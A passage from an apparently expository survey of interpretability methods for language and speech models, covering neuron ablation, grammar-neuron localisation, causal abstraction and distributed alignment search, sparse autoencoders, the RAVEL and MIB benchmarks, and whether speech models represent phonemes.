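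A neuron's activity can also be a poor guide to its importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports tests on 17 models that ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's errors rather than by activity, then removed those most selective for Chinese or for English. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the corresponding result for English was not reliable. When importance was estimated differently, the asymmetry between the two languages reversed. Taking both removals together, the targeted language suffered more in every model, so the selection did have a language-specific effect, but which language seemed to have its own neurons depended on the ranking method.

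### Neurons for grammar

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used functional localisation to test whether a model handles different rules of grammar with the same neurons. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2, Falcon 3, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Mistral). They mainly used BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, grouped into 12 categories.

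BLiMP pairs are minimal pairs in a looser sense than "pin" and "bin". Those are both English words and differ in meaning, whereas each BLiMP pair contrasts a correct sentence with one that breaks a rule, as "these book" does.

For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence and ignored their signs. They then selected the 1% of neurons with the highest t-values for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. To check stability, they repeated the selection on two separate halves of the pairs. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. They also made false pairs by labelling half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". The overlap then fell to 1.03%, so the stability doesn't come from a few neurons that vary a lot on any input.

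For the ablation test, they selected neurons using half of the pairs, set them to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points for Gemma and 12.7 for Mistral to 0.8 for DeepSeek. Accuracy did not reliably fall more for phenomena whose neurons were easier to find again. The correlation was weak (0.16) and could easily have arisen by chance.

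The size of the selection also matters. Removing the selected 0.5% of neurons lowered performance by 5.3 points, while removing a random 0.5% lowered it by 1.0. At 5%, the drops were 15.2 and 12.7 points, so most of the damage came from removing that many neurons, regardless of which ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of ranking and selects the top 5% in each module. Its neurons are in a different part of the network, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but a selection that large needs its own comparison with random removal.

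The main finding concerns agreement, the matching of forms between words. Neurons selected for one kind of agreement often turned up in the selection for another:

| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | Overlap with other agreement | Overlap with other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
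| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girls saw themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

In most other categories from linguistic theory, the phenomena had less overlap in their neurons. Phenomena involving quantifiers, words such as "every" and "no", shared only 2.1% of their neurons with each other and 3.0% with phenomena from other categories. No neuron in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar neuron.

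Agreement may still not be the property these neurons share. In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with a different one and left the grammar intact. The neurons that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13.3%. They take this as evidence that the agreement neurons mainly capture grammar, because it is slightly below the overlap between types of agreement. But it is well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar, so some of the shared neurons may respond to a changed word whether or not the change affects the grammar.

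The evidence from other languages is also uneven. In Gemma, the types of agreement in Russian shared 22% to 26% of their neurons, compared with 16% to 19% for agreement and other Russian grammar. In Chinese, the types shared only 0.5% to 2.5%, hardly more than chance. The claim that the pattern holds in Chinese is therefore hard to accept for overlap between types, although one type, pronoun number, was internally consistent at 32%. The matching of Chinese nouns with classifiers (words used when counting things) depends on meaning, such as shape or whether something is alive, so it may be a different phenomenon with the same name.

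In a larger comparison of subject–verb agreement across 57 languages, neuron overlap rose with grammatical similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe these analyses of overlap as primarily correlational. Their ablations show that the neurons selected for a phenomenon matter for it, but not how much the shared neurons contribute to agreement in general.

### What to put in place of a removed unit

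Removing a neuron from a calculation means replacing its value with another number, because the next layer still requires an input there. Suppose a neuron has the value 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. An experimenter who wants to remove this information has at least four choices.

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. This assumes that 0 means "no information", but this neuron is never near 0, and the later layers may respond badly to a value they have never received. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average, 10, which removes the distinction and keeps the typical size. This assumes that an average is harmless, but this neuron never takes the value 10 either.

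Resample ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value from another input, so it inserts 9 or 11, both normal values for this neuron. But inserting 9 in a sentence with a plural subject removes the right information and also gives the later layers wrong information, and the measured damage includes both effects. Activation patching is resample ablation with the other input chosen for its contrast. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, uses the constant that minimizes the model's average error. The assumption is that any remaining damage comes from the lost information. Unlike the mean, this constant depends on the task, so the experimenter has to search for it for each task.

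Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, object to the zero ablations of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Some neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even rounding these values can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that comparing activity tends to select such neurons because their values are large, and that the damage from zeroing them may have nothing to do with language.

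The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 20 leaves its t unchanged, because the difference and the spread grow together, so size alone doesn't get a neuron selected. But if a neuron with very large activations is selected for any other reason, setting it to zero would do great harm. The results for Gemma-2B are consistent with this. Removing a random 0.5% of its neurons barely changed its BLiMP score, but removing a random 1% lowered the average over three samples from 81% to 72%, which could happen if one sample included a neuron with especially large activations.

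Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their test with mean ablation. Removing the selected neurons now lowered scores by 7.9 points and removing random ones lowered them by 5.8, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2. They replaced each neuron's activity with a single average over all neurons in all layers, rather than with that neuron's own average. In five of the seven models this average was almost exactly zero, so the second experiment nearly repeated the first in those models. Most of the increase in damage from random removal probably came from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the original effect came from using an unnatural value.

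### Is there one network for language?

The neuroscientists wanted to know whether the brain has separate machinery for language. People with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that researchers can't make this comparison in a language model, because a model without its language neurons can't process the arithmetic question.

Hanna and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to do a task. They tested each circuit by leaving its connections unchanged and giving all the others values from a contrasting input. For each task, they added the most important connections until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, measured on the same scale as the normalised effect of a patch. This also addresses a gap in ordinary ablation, which can damage performance on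 a task without finding everything the task requires.

The study compared five tasks about the form of language with five about its use, in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks about form included subject–verb agreement and giving the plural of an invented word ("one trult, two trults"). The tasks about use included naming capitals and continuing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

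Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for different tasks about linguistic form did not share most of their connections, which is evidence against a single network for form. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either one. The median overlap was 0.15 for two tasks about form and 0.11 for a task about form and one about use. Rewriting the tasks about use without ordinary language, for example as "1842 < 18", made little difference to the overlap.

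The division was clearer when they ran the circuit for one task on another task. A circuit for one task about form recovered a median of 11% of the performance on another, while the medians between the two groups were 1% and 5%. These numbers are all small, but a clustering algorithm separated the tasks about form from the rest. The separation was clearer still when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons.

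In Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits, subject–verb agreement needed 27% of the neurons on average, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected only the top 1%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Hanna and colleagues counted neurons in the output of each attention head and feed-forward module, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues counted them in the running total after each layer. But the difference is large enough that the selected 1% is unlikely to account for most of the model's performance on agreement.

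### When removal changes nothing

If several different circuits can each do a task, removing one of them may have no effect. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and the OR case is an example with only two units. Hanna and colleagues note that some theorists treat degeneracy as evidence against separate modules, because no single circuit is necessary.

Self-repair makes the problem worse. In ordinary redundancy both units carry the information all along, but in self-repair a later component that contributed little before the removal starts to contribute after it, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and removing it causes a later head to raise its own contribution from 0 to 2. The logit difference then falls by only 1, whereas it would fall by 3 if the later head were held at its original value. The drop of 1 measures how much the model depends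 on the head, and the drop of 3 measures how much the head was contributing. Similarly, if Saussure's "redouter" were removed, its neighbours would absorb its content, and a linguist who looked only for missing meanings would conclude that the word had contributed nothing.

Removing units in groups can reveal units that back each other up. If the model still answers correctly when either A or B is removed alone, but fails when both are removed, then each unit was compensating for the loss of the other. It is hard to know which units to group, because a layer of 4,096 neurons has over 8 million pairs, and a backup may consist of many neurons in several layers.

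Redundancy can also result from treating single neurons as the units when the information lies along a direction. Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, and every neuron has an activation of 1. The amount along the direction is 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10. Setting one neuron to zero reduces it to 9.9, a change of only 1%, so removing the neurons one at a time would make all 100 look useless even if the model relies on that direction completely.

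Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found redundancy even in a network designed to have readable neurons. The feed-forward module is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and its neurons usually have no simple interpretation. Oskin replaced some of them with logical operations in a 125-million-parameter language model. Each replacement neuron computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs either A × B, meaning "A and B", or A × (1 − B), meaning "A but not B". For example, if A is 0.9 for "in a quotation" and B is 0.2 for "in a heading", the output for "in a quotation but not in a heading" is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

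A small share of these neurons tracked recognisable properties. Oskin reports that the model uses those properties, although the neurons that track them are individually redundant. Each neuron would look unimportant if ablated alone, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the properties were unimportant too.

The result may not carry over in detail to standard models because the architecture is unusual. Oskin calls it a negation-capable feed-forward network (NC-FFN). It still needs a block of ordinary neurons beside the logical ones, because training breaks down without them. The inputs A and B are usually directions spread over many neurons, so a neuron is not a self-contained unit even when its logic is written out.

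## How large is a unit: a neuron, a direction or a learned feature?

A network's activations don't come divided into units, so an experimenter has to choose how to divide them before exchanging any part of them. A poor choice can hide a unit that exists, even when there are only two neurons.

Suppose a network stores two variables, a and b, like this:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a − b

Later layers can recover a as (h₁ + h₂) / 2 and b as (h₁ − h₂) / 2. In the base run, a and b are both 0, so the neurons have the values 0 and 0. In the source run, a and b are both 1, so the neurons have the values 2 and 0. The result of an exchange depends on what the experimenter copies from the source run:

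| Copied into the base run | New activation | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

For the last row, the source activation (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), where the two neurons have equal values, and (1, −1), where they have opposite signs. The first part, the component along the direction (1, 1), encodes a. Copying only that part changes a and leaves b unchanged.

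Later layers need neuron 2 to distinguish a from b, but an experimenter who tested single neurons would report that neuron 1 carries both variables and neuron 2 carries nothing. With other inputs, such as a = 1 and b = 0 in the source run, copying neuron 1 sets both variables to 0.5, a value that neither had in either run.

### Comparing the network with a small program

The example works because a and b are known in advance. In a real network someone has to propose them, and causal abstraction tests the proposal. The experimenter writes a causal model, here a small program with named variables that does the same task as the network, and maps each variable to a part of the network. If the proposal is right, swapping a variable between two runs of the program should have the same result as swapping the matching part between two runs of the network.

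Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* and extend it to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, as a and b are above. They point out that in a sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because we can inspect all its numbers, but we lack an account that a person can follow.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives an example with two-digit addition. A program adds the ones, stores whether to carry a 1, and then adds the tens and the carry. The base input, 17 + 25, has a carry of 1 and a sum of 42. The source input, 30 + 47, has a carry of 0. If the program runs on the base input with the source's carry, it outputs 32. If part of a language model stores the carry, copying that part from the source run into the base run should make the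 model output 32 too. This is a demanding prediction because 32 isn't the correct answer to either problem.

One success could be luck, so experimenters repeat the comparison over many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = pairs on which the network's output matches the program's / all pairs tested

The pairs usually include some for which the exchange should change nothing, such as two sums that both have a carry, so the score partly measures invariance.

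The method can also separate two variables that ordinary patching would confuse. In one example, the base question is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The second option is right, so the model answers "C". The source question has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right, so the answer is "D". A part of the network that stores the position of the right option should change the base answer to "A", the fourth label in the base question. A part that stores the answer's label should change it to "D".

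Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the source of the coconut example, that interchange accuracy depends only on the program's outputs. Two programs that work differently but give the same outputs under every exchange tested would get the same score. The paper's method therefore uses no program. The experimenter lists the possible answers and states how an exchange should affect them, much as a linguist can predict "bin" without a theory of how speakers produce it.

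### Learning which direction to exchange

A layer with four thousand neurons has too many directions to try one by one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction, or a subspace of several directions, that behaves like the proposed variable. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, describe the procedure, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Choose a layer, a token position, a variable in the causal model and a number of dimensions k.
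2. Start with a random rotation of the activation space. A rotation gives every activation new coordinates without losing any information.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and express both activations in the new coordinates.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the answer that the causal model gives after the same exchange.
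6. Adjust the rotation slightly to make that answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.
7. Measure the interchange accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

The exchange in steps 3 and 4 amounts to one line of arithmetic:

new activation = (part of the source activation inside the subspace) + (part of the base activation outside it)

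In the two-neuron example, a rotation of 45 degrees solves the problem because it makes the first new coordinate proportional to a and the second proportional to b.

The training in step 6 usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expected answer. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.11, and any further increase lowers it again. Training therefore keeps rewarding a larger effect, even one larger than the network itself ever produces.

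This can go wrong in the two-neuron example. Suppose that later layers use only a, that training rewards any increase in a, and that a and b go from 0 to 1 together in every pair. Copying the whole activation raises a by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between neuron 1 and (1, 1) raises a by 1.21 and b by 0.5, so training would favor this direction over the correct one. The advantage disappears if b is as likely to fall as to rise when a rises, so the choice of pairs matters as much here as it did in ordinary patching.

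*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports this kind of excess in real models. It also proves that if the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. In the example, the chosen direction contributes 1.21 and the rest contributes −0.21, for a total of 1. A part's effect can exceed the whole effect only if the rest pushes the output the other way, and that can happen even if the part isn't a cleaner unit.

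In one test on movie reviews with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying a single DAS direction just before the output changed the logit difference three times as much as copying the whole activation there. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to maximize the expected answer's probability. Interchange accuracy often fails to reveal this excess because it measures only which answer scores highest. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not, by itself, stronger evidence for a unit.

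Training a subspace towards the correct answers can also be a mistake, because the causal model has to describe what the network does, including its errors. Muratore and Mathis ran Gemma-2 2B on school science questions, which it answered correctly about 80% of the time. They trained one subspace to transfer the correct answers and another to transfer the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. On test pairs whose source question the model answered wrongly, the subspace trained on the model's own answers transferred the model's answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the one trained on correct answers.

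Because a rotation keeps its axes perpendicular, DAS also can't isolate every variable that a network could store. If the example instead had h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, the only perpendicular exchange that never changes b would be copying neuron 1. With the same two runs as before, that gives the activation (2, 0), from which later layers would calculate a = 2. Isolating a requires changing the activation along (1, 0) by an amount that depends on both neurons.

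### Learning a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction, and they don't require the experimenter to propose a variable before training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Each element, or dictionary feature, has its own direction, and the directions needn't be perpendicular.

The autoencoder first turns an activation h into a list of strengths f, one for each dictionary feature. It then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them:

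f = ReLU(E(h − c) + r)

ĥ = Df + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, c and r are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The columns of D are the dictionary features' directions. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, training minimises this loss over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖ + (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the total strength of the dictionary features, and it makes training favour descriptions in which most strengths are zero. Most versions multiply the second term by an adjustable weight, because weighting it heavily gives short but inaccurate descriptions. Huang and colleagues gave their autoencoder 16,384 dictionary features for activations of 4,096 numbers.

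To exchange a dictionary feature, an experimenter encodes the base and source activations as lists of feature strengths, replaces the feature's strength in the base list with its strength in the source list, and decodes the edited base list. This introduces an error because the reconstruction ĥ rarely equals the original activation h. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger this error is, the less we can learn about the original model from the experiment. One remedy is to multiply the change in strength by the feature's direction and add only that to the original base activation.

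The experimenter still has to choose which dictionary features to exchange, usually by looking at when they are active. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) stresses that a feature with a high score in this search need not have a large effect in an intervention. Neurons selected by comparing activity have the same problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests on a toy network whose true directions were known. One type of autoencoder matched them with a precision of 1.00, but even a dictionary feature with the correct direction may not become active when the property is present. The matching also ignored sign, so it counted a direction and its exact opposite as equally good, although adding one has the opposite effect of adding the other.

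### Isolating one attribute

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. To test a unit claimed to store a city's continent, the experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the unit's value with its value from a run on a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". When the experimenter makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

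The first kind of test gives the Cause score, the share of exchanges that change the target attribute as expected. The second gives the Iso score, the share that leave the other attributes alone. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. A Disentangle score near 50% can mean that the exchanges had no effect, because an exchange that did nothing would score 0% on Cause and, if the model answers every question correctly, 100% on Iso.

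Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For entities that were not in the methods' training data, the Disentangle score was 40.5% for exchanging the whole activation, 48.6% for dictionary features, 52.2% for selected neurons and 56.5% for DAS.

Ordinary DAS learned subspaces that were too broad, because nothing in its training penalised changes to other attributes. Intervening on the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. When Huang and colleagues added the invariance checks to the training, the score rose to 60.1% on unseen entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on unseen sentences.

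Making a subspace larger generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, so the benchmark gives a rough estimate of a unit's size. The best method used subspaces of about 4% of the available dimensions, or about 160 out of 4,096, which is far larger than a single neuron or direction.

All five methods that trained on labelled examples had trouble separating some attributes. A city's country and language usually changed together, as did its latitude and longitude, though they could separate language from continent. The agreement between methods suggests that the difficulty lies in the model or the data. Country and language are closely linked, so few pairs of cities differ in only one of them, and the model may have had little reason to store them separately.

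The separation also depended on the layer. For a city's country, the Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An early layer may therefore have no separate unit for an attribute that is fairly well isolated in a later layer.

### Neurons, directions and dictionary features compared

The comparison in RAVEL wasn't quite even. Huang and colleagues chose neurons by the effect of exchanging them, but dictionary features by how well their strengths predicted an attribute. Mueller and colleagues used the same selection method for both in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They learned a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, which sets how much of its value comes from the source run:

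new value = (1 − mask) × base value + mask × source value

Training pushes each number in the mask towards 0 or 1 and rewards the answer that the causal model predicts. This selects the neurons or dictionary features to exchange. Mueller and colleagues also applied the mask to principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most.

The table gives interchange accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The columns for the right option's position and for a city's continent and country are for Gemma-2 2B, and the carry column is for Llama 3.1 8B. Muratore and Mathis added the last row, which is for a random subspace of the same size as the one DAS used.

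| What the exchange replaces | Position | Continent | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 37 (56) |
| Dictionary features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |
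| Random subspace | 33 (33) | – | – | 26 (26) |

For continent and country, an exchange that had no effect would score about 50%, because half the exchanges should change nothing and Mueller and colleagues removed questions that the model got wrong. The 57% for country is therefore a weak result, even though it is the best in its column.

Neurons scored higher than dictionary features, averaged over layers, in all 16 of the benchmark's comparisons between them, including those not shown here. The gap was often small, and in a few cases the dictionary features were one point ahead at the best layer. DAS beat neurons almost everywhere. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions at an angle to the neurons are generally better units, but that the dictionary features from existing autoencoders are no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the causal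 model's answers, while the autoencoders were trained without information about the task. The benchmark therefore shows that better directions exist, but not that a method without labels can find them.

The carry may not be a unit in these models. For Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 31%, and Mueller and colleagues describe the model's results as no better than chance. They suggest that the models may not calculate with a carry, or may store it in a way that no set of directions captures. Results were better for Llama 3.1, perhaps because it represents a multi-digit number as one token.

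The benchmark also includes the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which carry both the position of a repeated name and the name itself. Assigning whole heads to each signal partly separated the two, but a whole head was too large a unit in this case, and subspaces within the heads worked better. They lowered the squared error between predicted and measured logit differences from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

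### Later results

Nonlinear variants of DAS have since scored higher. In a public competition that used the benchmark, one such variant raised average accuracy in Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. A high score then reflects what the method has learned as well as what the network stores, and different alignments can pass the same test.

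*From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes a different kind of unit. Its method learns regions of the activation space and describes the variation within each region separately, instead of using one set of directions for the whole space. It learns the regions without labels. On the benchmark, it consistently beat the other methods that learn without labels and was often competitive with those that use them. The lack of labels therefore doesn't fully explain why dictionary features score poorly.

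Muratore and Mathis's method performed about as well as DAS when both had the same data and amount of training, though it did worse on RAVEL's attributes. They also trained a subspace for the position of the correct option on questions with one set of labels, then tested it unchanged on questions with other labels. The exchange always worked when both questions had lowercase labels, and it worked in 92% to 96% of pairs when only the source question had digits. When only the base question had digits, the answer followed the source's position in just 45% to 49% of pairs, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly.

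So the subspace represents position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels. But the model must also have another way to answer questions with digits, which a test on letters alone would have missed. The result resembles Hjelmslev's suspended commutation.

### Does the network calculate with these units?

Even a unit that passes every exchange test may not be one of the elements the network calculates with. For example, a speech model that distinguishes p, b, t and d could store two properties: whether the sound is voiced, and whether the speaker makes it with the lips or the tongue. It could instead store four separate sounds, or memorise each recording. All three descriptions can fit the model's behaviour on the tested recordings.

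Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't favour the network's own elements over other descriptions. In the first two-neuron example, the activation (2, 0) contains both a and b. With directions scaled to length 1, separate dictionary features for a and b each need a strength of 1.41, a total of 2.83. A single feature for "a and b together", along neuron 1, needs only 2. If the combination is common, the penalty on total strength favours the combined feature, even if every later layer uses a and b separately. Dictionaries of different sizes may also divide the same activations differently.

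The true elements can be hard to identify even when the whole network can be inspected. Researchers studied a small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock. They first described one of its modules as multiplying sines and cosines and later found that it approximates an integral, though both descriptions gave the right outputs.

A sum of dictionary features may also leave out how the features affect one another. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy beside "birthday" and anxiety beside "diagnosis". Claflin added a component for such combinations to an autoencoder for a 3-billion-parameter model and reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error by 41%. But in an earlier version, simple weighted sums accounted for over 95% of the correction, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger ordinary dictionary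 might capture some of it. The evidence for true interactions comes mainly from one element, which Claflin picked from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the test sentences.

People usually defend such units by arguing that a useful division into cases may be enough. If a model behaves the same way within each of four groups of inputs but differently from group to group, a tester can check a few examples from each group instead of every input. Software testers do the same when they divide a program's possible inputs into classes. Trubetzkoy's rules also sort sounds into classes that speakers can exchange, and linguists found those classes useful without knowing how the brain produces them.

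The defence works as long as new inputs fall into the old cases. A list of four sounds implies nothing about k and g, whereas voicing implies that they differ in the same way as p and b. An exchange between runs of a speech model can sometimes show which description is right. If the model stores voicing separately, copying the voicing from a run on "din" into a run on "pin" should make it recognise "bin". If it stores d only as a whole, copying the unit for d should make it recognise "din".

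## Do speech models represent phonemes?

Linguists devised the exchange test for phonemes, so a speech model is the obvious network to try it on. Most of the research concerns self-supervised models, which learn from recordings without transcriptions. HuBERT, for example, learns by predicting which of a fixed set of sound categories each hidden slice of a recording belongs to. The categories come from automatically clustering the audio, not from labels showing which sounds count as the same in a language.

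It is hard to tell whether a speech model represents phonemes or only phones. A phone is a speech sound classified by how speakers make it and how it sounds, regardless of its role in a particular language. The clear l of "lean" and the dark l of "milk" are different phones but the same English phoneme. A model that distinguishes phones has phonetic information, but to represent phonemes it must also group phones as a particular language does. Different phonemes are usually different phones too, so testing a model on most recordings can't show which kind of information it has.

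### Adding and subtracting sounds

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, asked whether sounds in a speech model can be added and subtracted. If the difference between [d] and [t] is voicing, adding that difference to [p] should give [b]:

[b] ≈ [p] + ([d] − [t])

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each sound, one for where in the mouth the speaker makes it and one for voicing. If [t] is (3, 0), [d] is (3, 1) and [p] is (1, 0), then [d] − [t] + [p] is (1, 1), which is what the model should compute for [b].

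Choi and colleagues built such analogies using PanPhon, a database that describes each phone by 21 distinctive features. Four phones form an analogy if the first differs from the second in exactly the way the third differs from the fourth. The researchers found 236 sets of four in English recordings and 468 in recordings of 95 other languages. They represented each phone by averaging the model's activations over the slices it spanned.

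They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the analogy above, they calculated three averages over many random recordings:

1. the similarity between a real [b] and the sum [p] + [d] − [t]
2. the similarity between two real examples of [b] (the same-phone baseline)
3. the similarity between a real [b] and some other phone picked at random (the different-phone baseline)

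The analogy succeeds if the sum is more similar to [b] than a random phone is, but less similar than another [b]. The table gives the percentage of analogies that succeeded. All three models were trained only on English speech. MFCCs are a standard, unlearned summary of a sound's spectrum.

| | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92 | 93 |
| HuBERT | 94 | 45 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61 | 39 |
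| MFCCs | 19 | 19 |
| MFCCs, with each phone cut out of the recording first | 67 | 50 |

The last row comes from an appendix and weakens the comparison. In the main test, Choi and colleagues processed the whole recording and then took the part for one phone. When they cut out the phone first, the MFCCs did better than wav2vec 2.0 on English, and better than both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on the other languages. They suspect the improvement comes from adjusting the loudness of each phone separately. Much of the regularity that the analogies detect is therefore present in the sound before any learning. However, the MFCCs succeeded by narrow margins, because nearly all the similarities were close to 1.

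The different-phone baseline is also easy to beat. A random phone may be a vowel, and [p] is more like [b] than most phones are, so [p] might pass the test even without the added voicing. A second test avoids this problem by checking whether [d] − [t] resembles [b] − [p] more than it resembles mismatched differences. The speech models again beat the spectral summaries, but their best layers were now in the middle of the network rather than at the end.

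### Changing a sound by degrees

Choi and colleagues also turned the altered activations back into sound. They calculated a voicing vector by subtracting the average activation for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones. They then added some multiple of it to WavLM's last layer during one phone:

new activation = old activation + λ × voicing vector

The number λ ranged from −5 to 5. A vocoder, a separate network trained to convert WavLM's activations into audio, produced the new recording.

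The sound changed gradually. With [b], a negative λ made the vocal folds start vibrating later after the lips opened. A positive λ made them start earlier, and with large values they began vibrating while the lips were still closed. Vectors for seven other distinctive features, including nasality and lip rounding, also changed the acoustic measurements in the expected direction. Adding the rounding vector to the vowel [i], as in "see", lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, although English has no rounded vowel made at the front of the mouth.

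A single pair of phones gave a poor estimate of these vectors. The difference between one voiced phone and one voiceless phone typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector computed from all the consonants. This is probably because the two phones in a pair often differ in several ways, as the first sounds of "pin" and "bin" do.

### Phonetic or phonemic?

These results are good evidence that speech models store phonetic properties in a regular way, but weaker evidence that they represent phonemes. The experiment tested a division linguists had already made, because Choi and colleagues took the distinctive features from PanPhon. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a vector captures a distinctive feature that defines a class of sounds or just a consistent phonetic difference.

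The results for other languages also favour the phonetic interpretation. Of the 468 analogies, 316 included a phone that English doesn't use. WavLM did as well on these languages as on English, whereas a model organised around the contrasts of English would have no category for such phones. HuBERT's drop from 94% to 45% could mean that it is more closely tied to English, but the recordings also differed in ways other than language.

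The gradual change in voicing suggests the same conclusion. The delay before the vocal folds vibrate forms a scale from [b] through plain [p] to [pʰ]. Thai divides this scale into three phonemes and English into two. Choi and colleagues found evidence for the scale, but phonemes depend on where a language divides that scale. Their English recordings provided no analogies for aspiration, so that part of the experiment can't separate aspiration from voicing either.

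Two tests can distinguish phonemic from phonetic representations. One compares languages that divide the same sounds into different phonemes, because phonemic information must differ between them, while phonetic information could be the same. The other uses allophones within one language. In a model that recognises English words, replacing the activation for a clear l with one for a dark l should leave the word unchanged (the invariance check), whereas replacing it with one for r should turn "lock" into "rock" (the commutation).

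A self-supervised model receives only sound, not meaning, so it may lack the information to learn such groupings. It may recover some of this information by learning words. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that activations in the later layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 still predict words fairly well after information about phonemes and sequences of up to three phonemes is removed.

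### Allophones of p

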